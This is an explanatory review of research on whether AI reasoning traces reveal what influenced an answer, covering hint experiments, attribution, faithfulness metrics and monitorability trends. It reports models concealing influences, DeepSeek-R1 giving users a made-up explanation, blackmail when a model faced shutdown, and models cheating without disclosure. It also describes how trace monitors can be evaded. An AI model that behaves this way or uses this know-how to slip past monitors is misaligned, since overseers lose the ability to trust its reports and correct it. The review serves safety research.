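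Emmons and colleagues tested this on Gemini models with two kinds of hint. A simple hint gave a wrong answer directly in the data around the question, and a complex hint gave a rule from which the model had to calculate the wrong answer. The models often followed simple hints without saying so. They followed complex hints only slightly more often than chance, and when they did, the calculation usually appeared in the trace.

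Dhoot and colleagues repeated the experiment on eleven models from six families, using questions that each model could usually answer correctly. With simple hints, all eleven chose the hinted option without disclosing the hint more often than they chose that option when given no hint, by 3 to 38 percentage points. With complex hints, this gap nearly disappeared for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often but almost always disclosed doing so.

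The results fit the argument, but they have another possible explanation. A model might ignore a complex hint because it can't decode it without writing out the steps, or because having to reason about a hint openly makes the model less likely to use it. Dhoot and colleagues say their experiment can't separate the two. They also found that models usually wrote out their use of a hint even when they could have decoded it without a trace. In a wider test with five kinds of encoded hint, no model silently followed any kind more than 30% of the time, and the need for a trace did not predict how often models mentioned the hint. Some of this openness is therefore a habit, and they warn that it could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor that reads the trace.

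In these experiments the hint itself required the calculation, but many inputs can influence an answer without requiring any. For example, a model may need a long trace to reach a diagnosis, yet use the patient's sex without calculating anything. Arcuschin and colleagues briefly note that a necessary trace "need not contain all the information the model uses".

### Four levels of necessity

Bürger and colleagues extended this point with a scale that distinguishes cases where the model needs the trace to reach the answer from cases where it needs the trace to process a particular input.

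| Level | Condition | Example: a diagnosis influenced by age |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model may not need the trace | It can name the illness at once |
| 1 | The model needs the trace to reach the answer | It must convert laboratory values first, but can take account of age in one pass at the end |
| 2 | The input can't take effect separately from the trace | Age slightly tilts many steps that are mainly about other things |
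| 3.m | The model needs at least *m* consecutive passes devoted mainly to the input | It has to work out what the patient's age implies |

Each level includes the conditions of the ones before it. Bürger and colleagues think Emmons and colleagues very likely tested level 3.m, because a model can't follow a coded hint without taking several steps to decode it. They set out to test levels 1 and 2.

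### How often did an input matter?

The researchers chose problems that are hard to answer without reasoning and have many possible answers, so that a lucky guess is unlikely. In the thyroid task, a model reads 22 facts about a patient and chooses among ten diagnoses. The researchers deleted one fact at a time and compared how often the model gave the correct diagnosis with and without that fact. They drew two separate batches of up to 1,000 traces for each patient, fact and condition.

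Let *p*₁₁ be the probability of the correct answer when the fact is present and the model reasons, and *p*₀₁ the probability when the fact is missing and the model reasons. The excess fraction, a measure from epidemiology, is

$$R = \frac{\max(0,\;p_{11}-p_{01})}{p_{11}}$$

Suppose the model is right in 600 of 1,000 traces with the fact and in 480 of 1,000 without it. Then *R* = (0.60 − 0.48)/0.60 = 0.20. If the model could reach the right answer without the fact's influence in at most 480 of the 1,000 traces that include it, then at least 120 of the 600 correct answers, or 20%, depended on the fact.

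The true share may be higher than *R*. Bürger and colleagues give the example of a model that is always right with a laboratory value and right half the time without it, so *R* is 0.5. But the model might have relied on the value in every trace, even where other evidence would have been enough, which would make the true share 1.

The articulation rate *π* is the share of correct responses in which the trace uses the fact as a reason. Dividing it by *R* gives the monitorability score:

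$$M = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\pi}{R}\right)$$

If the model used the fact as a reason in 12 of the 600 correct traces, *π* would be 0.02 and the score 0.02/0.20 = 0.10. A score below 1 means the model cited the fact less often than the fact must have affected its answer.

They calculated the score only where removing the fact lowered the rate of correct answers by more than 8 percentage points. They used one batch of traces to decide which cases passed this threshold and the other to calculate the score. With a single batch, cases in which chance had exaggerated the effect would have been more likely to pass, making *R* too high and the score too low.

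The level 1 test included only cases in which the model answered correctly less than 1% of the time when it had to answer immediately. In those cases, the trace can't merely justify an answer the model could already give.

A language model judged whether each trace left out a fact, merely mentioned it or used it in the reasoning. Only using the fact counted as articulation, since the models often began by restating the whole patient record. The judge agreed with the researchers on 93% to 95% of 498 labels. For every failure they reported, the researchers also checked ten traces in which the judge had found no use of the fact, and they agreed with the judge each time.

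### Sex and a query about thyroxine

When Qwen3-8B diagnosed thyroid disease, the patient's sex and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 19% and 24%, respectively, of the correct answers that needed reasoning, but the model almost never used either as a reason in its trace. The entry records whether there was a query over the patient's use of thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. The percentages are averages over the cases that passed the 8-point threshold, not over all patients. On a second medical task with 48 diagnoses, age and sex also had scores far below 1.

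Bürger and colleagues then tested whether the fact could have influenced the answer without going through the trace. They took traces that the model had written without the fact, stopped each at 20 points and made the model answer. They found the earliest point after which its preferred answer no longer changed. They then put the fact back into the prompt, kept the trace's words and stored vectors fixed, and had the model answer again. The direct effect was about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine query. When they fixed only the words, these shares rose to 8% and 22%, so for the thyroxine query some influence passed through the vectors of unchanged text.

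Most of the influence therefore seems to have passed through the reasoning, which places these cases at level 2. The evidence is narrower than for level 1, covering one diagnosis, with 13 qualifying patients for sex and 14 for the thyroxine query. Because the 20 points are about a twentieth of the trace apart, the test point can also fall slightly after the model has settled on an answer, when that answer is harder to change.

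Recursive attribution has the most to offer in this case. Flat attribution would measure the small direct effect of the patient's sex but miss most of its influence, and reading the trace would not reveal that influence either. Bürger and colleagues did not test whether a tracing method could recover it.

They offer three possible explanations. The fact might slightly bias many steps. The model might use it implicitly, for example by applying different normal ranges to men and women without writing that it does so. Or the model might reason about it internally and write about something else. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

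The wording of the prompt may also affect the result. In both sample prompts for the diagnosis the researchers studied most closely, the relevant sentence says that the patient does *not* have a query about thyroxine use, so deleting it removes little medical information. The researchers required an effect in more than five patients to exclude quirks of a single prompt, but all the thyroid prompts follow the same template, so a quirk could recur in each. Rewording the sentence without changing its meaning would show whether the content or the phrasing was responsible. If the phrasing was responsible, the trace still omits something that changed the answer, but few people would expect a model to cite wording as a reason.

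### Why the result does not settle a single response

In the example with 600 correct answers, at least 120 depended on the fact, but the experiment doesn't show which ones. We could remove the fact, run the model again and see which answers change, but an answer may also change by chance because the model samples its tokens.

Fixing the random seed doesn't solve this. Removing the sentence that states a fact slightly changes the probabilities at some steps, so a different token appears and the two traces diverge, even if the fact was irrelevant to the answer. Bürger and colleagues point out that two seeds could produce identical traces when the fact is present, but only one of them might lead to a different answer when it is removed. The test would then label the fact influential in one response and irrelevant in the other, even though the two responses are the same.

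The score can therefore show a hospital that a model's diagnoses depend on a patient's sex more often than its reasoning mentions, but not whether sex determined a particular patient's diagnosis.

Bürger and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the method. They want a trace to name the key factors behind an answer, but "key" has no exact definition, so they assume that any fact with a sizeable effect counts. The score also can't identify facts that did not matter, so a model that cited every fact as a reason would get a perfect score. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for the misbehaviour that safety researchers worry about. The experiments took about 5,000 GPU hours, which restricted them to models with at most 31 billion parameters.

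### How an unnamed input changes the reasoning

Macar and colleagues found that hinted answers became gradually more common when they transplanted hinted traces, which fits the idea of many small biases. In what they call "nudged reasoning", the hint slightly shifts the model's choices at each step about which fact to recall, how to present it and whether to reconsider. On this view, the trace is a real but biased reasoning process, and a reader may not find a single false sentence in it.

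A hiring experiment tested for the same pattern. Qwen3-8B read eight résumés under names typical of Black or White, male or female candidates, and decided whether to offer an interview. Traces almost never cite ethnicity or gender in such tasks. But the kinds of sentences in the traces differed between Black women and White men, and sentences more common for one group tended to push the decision in that group's direction, though the correlation was weak (0.25). In a separate statistical analysis, which sentences appeared in the trace accounted for an average of 77.5% of the effect of the candidate's name.

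That last figure probably overstates how much of the bias worked through the stated reasons. The analysis records which sentences appeared alongside each decision, without resampling them. Macar and colleagues note that a sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is no" goes with a negative decision 99% of the time but has almost no effect of its own. If the analysis included sentences like that, they would absorb part of the effect without explaining it.

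Small biases are also hard for attribution methods to detect. Suppose a hint raises the probability of each of 20 sentences from 20% to 25%, which increases each sentence's log-probability by only 0.22. A statement such as "X1 = 4821" might raise the probability that the model writes those digits from 0.0001 to almost 1, a log-probability increase of 9.2. The hint would get a low score at every step, yet together the 20 changes make that exact sequence of sentences 87 times as likely. Adding up the influence along all paths, as CAGE and VTRACE do, could recover some of this effect.

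### Casual remarks and instructions

How the prompt presents an influence also affects whether a model names it. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) gave seven reasoning models the same irrelevant details in two forms. In the implicit form, the prompt mentioned the detail in passing, for instance that people had criticised one airline's labour practices. In the explicit form, the user told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had done so. A GPT-5 monitor, told which detail to look for, then read the reasoning behind each changed response and judged whether the detail had influenced it.

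The table shows how often it said yes. The last column shows the results with an added system prompt that a developer might write to keep a model on topic, such as an instruction to focus on practical factors.

| Task | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | 62% | 16% | 5% |
| Ratings of essays, job candidates, patients and creative writing | 68% | 57% | 25% |
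| Hard multiple-choice questions | 60% | 5% for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini | not tested |
| Choosing a software library | 94% | 93% | 57% |

In the multiple-choice task, the implicit influence was that the correct answers in the worked examples were all in the same position, which the models seldom mentioned. In the coding task, they nearly always discussed the remark, perhaps because it is natural to weigh a colleague's preference or a concern about a library's contributors when recommending software.

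In the everyday choices, the guidance barely reduced how often the remark changed the model's choice, but it removed most mentions of it from the reasoning traces. A developer who read the traces after adding such a prompt could wrongly conclude that it had fixed the bias.

The detection rates should be read with some caution. The monitor examined individual responses that had changed, except in the ratings task, where the researchers tested for a statistical shift. The reasoning of Bürger and colleagues implies that some of the changed responses would have changed without the remark. This matters most for the hard multiple-choice questions, where models were right only 7% to 31% of the time and their answers were probably unstable. The monitor also saw only a summary of the three Claude models' reasoning, because Anthropic's interface doesn't provide the full text, and a summary could omit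 a brief mention. These problems affect both forms of the detail, so they can't easily explain a gap as large as the one on everyday choices.

### What is left of the necessity argument

Duzan and Stickland also made the influence depend on reasoning. They split the claim that an airline had mistreated workers into a chain of facts: one company operates the airline, another handles its ground services, and that contractor was fined for withholding overtime pay. They scattered these facts through the prompt and checked that the models could not connect them without a reasoning trace.

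On everyday choices, this raised detection from 12% to 51%. Detection rose from 6% to 76% for Claude Opus 4.5, but only from 31% to 33% for Grok 3 Mini. A model that has to work through the chain usually leaves some sign of it, as Emmons and colleagues would predict. The monitor still missed about half of the changed choices. Some of those may have changed by chance, and a model can also write out the chain without saying that it affected the choice.

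The 2026 results therefore narrow the argument. It holds up fairly well for an influence that needs its own calculation, such as a coded hint. But a trace doesn't always reveal what influenced an answer, even when the model needed the trace to reach it. In the thyroid cases, the model needed the trace and still didn't name the patient's sex.

Models also need a trace for fewer tasks as they improve, so an influence that one model has to write out may need no visible steps in its successor. Most of the models needed a trace for chains of six links, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 could handle those without one, so the researchers had to use 15 links for them. Dhoot and colleagues found that a trace substantially improved most models' accuracy at multiplying large numbers, but raised Opus 4.8's by at most 12 percentage points.

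### Asking the model afterwards

If the trace doesn't name a source, a user might ask the model why it gave its answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* by planting an influence at a known place in the trace. They asked models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a sentence into the trace telling the model to leave out an item it almost always included, such as Einstein. The model then continued the trace as if it had written the sentence itself. "Extreme" sentences gave hatred of humans as the reason for the omission, while "plausible" ones gave reasons such as pseudoscientific groups having misused Einstein's name.

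Without the inserted sentences, all three models included the expected item more than 99% of the time. With an extreme sentence inserted, the rate fell to 26% for DeepSeek-R1 and about 8% for two Qwen3 models. This is causal evidence that the answer can depend on the trace, but the inserted text was a direct order to omit something, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary reasoning steps.

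The researchers next asked the model why the item was missing. They counted a reply as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own.

| | Extreme reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 14% |

Instead, the models often gave other explanations, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields. The rates for plausible reasons may be somewhat too low, because the 30,000 follow-up questions Hao and colleagues report match the number of all responses with an insertion, including those that still listed the item. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 44% of its lists under plausible reasons. If all its disclosures came from the other 56%, its disclosure rate among those lists would be about 63%. The same correction raises its rate for extreme reasons only from 5% to 7%.

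In two closely examined conversations, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned in its later reasoning that it had deliberately left out Einstein, then planned a more acceptable explanation for the user. The system prompt in those conversations described the model's reasoning as private, which may have encouraged it to withhold the reason. But the low rates for extreme reasons suggest that a model's later account is a poor way to find the source of an answer, even when that source is a sentence in its own trace. Flat attribution over the trace would have a better chance of finding it.

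Models can also state reasons that had little effect on their decisions, so a reader who trusts those reasons can name the wrong cause. Macar and colleagues studied scenarios in which a model learns that a company plans to shut it down and may respond with blackmail. They resampled the reasoning traces to remove sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" until nothing similar remained, which took only one to four attempts on average. The model's decisions hardly changed. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

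## When can a reasoning trace be used to explain an answer?

A reasoning trace can leave out an input that changed the answer or give a reason that had no effect on it. Researchers disagree about whether such a trace can still explain the answer, partly because they mean different things by "explain".

### What counts as an explanation

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets the strictest standard. It calls a trace faithful only if the steps follow sound reasoning, the answer causally depends on them, and they disclose all the relevant causes. The trace doesn't have to match the model's internal computation one-to-one. One of the paper's examples is a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm, whose perimeter is 30 cm. If the prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", a model may copy 32 into its last step without mentioning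 the source, and a reader would then attribute the error to the model's arithmetic.

They criticize other researchers for treating chain-of-thought as a way to interpret the model. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain-of-thought did this, including 16 of 42 papers on medicine and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems.

This definition's requirement that the reasoning be sound is debatable. In the algebra problem where a model wrote "C is 0", the faulty step produced the faulty answer, so the trace showed what had gone wrong, yet it would still count as unfaithful. Someone looking for a bug needs the steps to have caused the answer, whereas a doctor deciding whether to accept a diagnosis also needs them to be medically sound. Some researchers would settle for soundness alone, since a doctor can check a textbook argument even if the model copied the diagnosis from similar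 cases in its training data. Barez and colleagues reply that such an argument can hide a systematic bias.

They would accept a causal trace, one whose steps affect the answer, as partial progress. Their simplest test is to change a step and check whether the answer changes. But they describe models that can reach the same result in several ways. For example, a model may still answer that the square root of 144 is 12 after a researcher deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12". The test therefore shows whether the model needed a step, and it can miss steps that the model used but didn't need.

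Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, want to use traces for oversight. A trace containing "Let's sabotage" is useful for that even if it omits half of what led to the action. Like Emmons and colleagues, they expect a model's trace to show any reasoning the model can't do without writing it down. On easier tasks, they rely on the model's tendency to write out its reasoning anyway.

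A suspicious trace is a good reason to investigate, but Korbak and colleagues warn that a harmless-looking one is not strong evidence of safety. They also call the value of traces fragile, because developers could lose it by rewarding traces that look good, by greatly expanding training that rewards only correct answers, or by building models that reason in vectors instead of words. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both papers. Their positions are compatible because a trace can be too incomplete to explain an answer and still reveal a plan to cause harm.

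Later work on oversight has largely replaced faithfulness with monitorability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two aspects of it, a trace's legibility and coverage. Neither the definition nor the measure requires a reader to find the source of a particular answer.

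Zaman and Srivastava argue that an incomplete trace can still explain an answer. They require the trace to match the computation behind the decision and to give enough detail for an outside observer to reproduce the prediction. A trace can give that much detail and still omit a factor that affects the decision. For example, a trace that cites an applicant's debts may let an observer predict that the model will refuse a loan, but not that it would have approved the loan if the applicant's religion had been different. *Position* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which researchers change the factors that the trace presented as decisive and check whether the model then behaves as the trace implied. Even this test can miss a factor that the trace never mentions.

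METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) suggests that traces might contain enough information to monitor models in practice. METR, which evaluates AI models, compares a trace to a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan. This comparison suits attribution, which treats the trace as text the model used, whether or not it describes the model's reasons.

In a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, biased prompts changed answers without any trace mentioning the bias. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, interprets this as evidence against the idea that the question affects the answer only through the trace. If so, the question could affect the answer both through the trace and directly. But this argument assumes that the traces stay roughly the same, and small differences in wording or emphasis could also carry a bias, as in the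 thyroid diagnoses.

### Can attribution check a trace?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, proposed a check called CC-SHAP. It compares the inputs that contribute to the answer with those that contribute to the explanation, which can be a trace or an account written afterwards. The method estimates the Shapley value *φ* of each input token *j* for each output token *t*, normalises these values and averages them:

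$$r_j^t=\frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i|\phi_i^t|}\qquad c_j=\frac1T\sum_t r_j^t\qquad \text{CC-SHAP}=\cos\big(c^{\text{answer}},\,c^{\text{explanation}}\big)$$

*T* is the number of output tokens. The cosine is 1 if both outputs draw on the inputs in the same proportions and 0 if the two profiles are unrelated.

Parcalabescu and Frank ran their own faithfulness test and eight older ones on 11 open models, using five tasks with 100 examples each. The older tests gave widely different results. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of one Llama 2 model's explanations rated faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. Parcalabescu and Frank concluded that all these tests, including their own, measure self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

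Their results support the second half of that claim. On the three tasks in their main results, CC-SHAP scores for traces ranged from −0.21 to 0.35. GPT-2 had the highest score, on a common-sense task where it was right 49% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Absorption is a problem for the claim that consistency is necessary. Suppose a prompt consists of a question and a file of facts, and the answer gets 98% of its attribution from the trace, 1.8% from the question and 0.2% from the facts. CC-SHAP normalises over input tokens, so if the trace stays in place but doesn't count as input, the answer's profile becomes 90% question and 10% facts. If the trace's own profile is 20% question and 80% facts, the cosine similarity between the two profiles is only 0.35, even though the model wrote the trace mostly from the facts and the answer mostly from the trace. A low score can therefore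 occur because the answer relied on the trace.

Removing the trace before scoring the answer would avoid this, but it would test a direct answer, which the model might reach differently. Recursive attribution has the opposite problem, because it makes the answer's profile match the trace's almost automatically. It passes the trace's 98% back to the trace's sources, so most of the answer's profile now comes from the trace's. The answer's profile becomes 21% question and 79% facts, and the cosine rises to almost exactly 1. A trace that only justified an answer the model had already chosen could score just as high.

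CC-SHAP also doesn't compare the inputs with what the trace says about them. A patient's sex could influence the trace and the answer equally, producing a perfect match, even if the trace never mentioned it.

Attribution is more useful for checking a specific statement. If a trace contains "according to the March payslip, income is £4,000", a researcher can use attribution to check whether the figure traces to that payslip. Changing the income on the payslip and rerunning the model would then show whether the figure in the trace changes too.

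### How well do faithfulness metrics work?

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compares metrics with human labels of whether individual traces are faithful. It covers four models and four domains, with 1,364 traces in all. It reports agreement as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The table shows kappa, multiplied by 100, for several tests on logic questions.

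| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding mistakes to the trace | 12.3 | 21.6 | 29.6 | 6.1 |
| Paraphrasing the trace | 4.6 | 10.8 | 26.0 | 4.4 |
| Removing steps | −7.6 | −5.6 | 15.2 | −3.1 |
| Answering early | −10.7 | −14.6 | 2.3 | 12.5 |
| Random guessing | −15.3 | −5.5 | −2.5 | 2.1 |

Adding mistakes did best on three of the four models, but even its highest score is far below 100, which would be perfect agreement. The scores are also noisy because each combination of model and domain has only about 85 traces, which gives a standard error of roughly 11 points, and random guessing scored −15.3 on one model. Accuracy can look much better than kappa. Another test, which shuffles the answer options, agreed with 74% of the labels for Gemini, but its kappa was only 5.6 because chance would give about 72%.

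A reanalysis, *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), found that metric-based detection fails when the models' answers are wrong, which is when users most need it. It also found that the benchmark's documentation had swapped the codes for right and wrong answers.

Human labels are uncertain evidence. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that people can't judge whether an explanation matches a computation they can't see, so low agreement between labels and metrics might reflect faults in either or both. Researchers can avoid human judgement by building tasks in which they know what the model must have computed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that such ground truth is tied to particular tasks and may not carry over to others. A good score on a faithfulness metric is therefore not enough to show that an individual trace is faithful.

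### Matching the method to the question

No single method covers everything a user might want to know about an answer.

| Question | Method | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| What did the model use in its last step? | Flat attribution | The full trace and, for most methods, access to the model |
| Which parts of the prompt may have shaped the reasoning? | Recursive attribution | The same, with more computation |
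| Does this input affect the answer? | Changing the input and having the model reason again | Only the answers, over many runs |
| What reasons does the model give? | Reading the trace | The full trace |

### Example: a refused loan

Suppose a bank uses an open-weight model to assess a loan file of 300 sentences, and the model recommends refusing the loan. According to its trace, monthly debts of £1,840 are 46% of an income of £4,000, which is over the bank's 42% limit. The figures in this example are invented.

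Flat attribution gives 85% of the credit to the line containing the 46% figure, so the loan officer knows which calculation to check. But the file may still have had a large influence, and refusal may already have been determined before the model did the calculation.

Recursive attribution leads from the 46% to the list of debts, the bank's limit and a payslip. The payslip is a year old, and a newer one in the same file gives an income of £4,600, which would bring the ratio down to 40%. The officer has found a factual error without reading all 300 sentences. Another highly ranked sentence is an adviser's note that the applicant "seemed evasive". At this stage the note is only a possible influence on the decision, and its share of the attribution does not measure its effect.

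The bank then has the model reason from scratch 200 times on each version of the file. The model refuses the loan in 70% of runs with the original file, 25% with the old payslip corrected and 56% with the adviser's note removed. The payslip clearly matters. Removing the note lowers the refusal rate by 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 23. Using the same excess fraction as Bürger and colleagues, the bank estimates that at least 20% of the refusals with the original file depended on the note. The bank can conclude that the note affects how often the model refuses this applicant, but it can't tell whether the note was decisive in the original refusal.

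Finally, the bank reads the traces of the 140 refusals with the original file and finds the note cited as a reason in 3. That is about 2%, far below 20%, so the traces underreport the note's influence. The bank can't conclude that the model was hiding the note, because the note may have slightly biased many steps, or the reader may have missed something. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes traces that omit the necessary information, traces that contain it in a form that is hard to understand, and traces in which it is clear but the monitor still predicts wrongly.

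The bank could honestly tell the applicant that the recorded calculation used an outdated income, but not that the debt ratio was the only reason for the refusal.

Testing every sentence this way would take 60,000 runs, plus 200 for the original file. Testing only the six candidates from recursive attribution would take 1,200, plus the same 200. But tests of tracing methods have not yet shown that low-ranked sentences have no effect, and small biases are easy to miss. The bank should therefore also test details that must not affect a loan, such as religion, wherever they rank.

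### When the full reasoning is hidden

Most attribution methods can't be used on a model available only through a company's interface. Gradients, relevance propagation and FlashTrace require the model's internal values. Removal methods require the probability of a fixed piece of text, which many providers don't supply. CC-SHAP also requires probabilities, and takes about four minutes per example. An outsider can still change the prompt and rerun the model, since this requires only the model's answers.

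Some providers also withhold the full trace. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), Anthropic's and OpenAI's interfaces return only a summary of the reasoning. The model did not read this summary when it wrote its answer, so attributing the answer to the summary's sentences would credit text that had no effect on it. The summary may also omit an input that appeared in the trace.

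Outside evaluators may get more access, though companies have granted pre-release access voluntarily, according to Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for dangerous behaviour.

Publishing full traces would let users read the reasoning and would remove one obstacle to attribution, but it might make the traces less informative. Korbak and colleagues point out that companies would be under pressure to train models to write traces that look safe. They therefore make no recommendation about showing traces to users.

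### Recent frontier models

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) concludes from pre-release tests that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they anticipated.

One of those properties is that the model needs to write out hard reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for previously tested models. If such models still write traces for problems they can solve internally, recursive attribution may more often find the sources of a justification rather than the sources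 of the answer.

The institute also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but struggled to keep it up over traces of tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that the report has no figures on how often models omit content in ordinary use, but omissions do occur without explicit instructions. In separate tests of cheating, AISI found that every model attempted to cheat, and that models often did not reason about it in their traces or reliably report it when asked.

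OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the trend to how developers build models. Better text prediction and some architectural changes improve a model's ability to reason without a trace, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase its ability to control what its trace contains. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect traces to become harder to monitor as models improve.

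Training might counter some of this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training directly for monitorability made traces more informative, even in models whose monitorability had already declined. The paper leaves open how well these gains would survive further training or attempts to evade monitoring, especially as models get better at reasoning without a trace.
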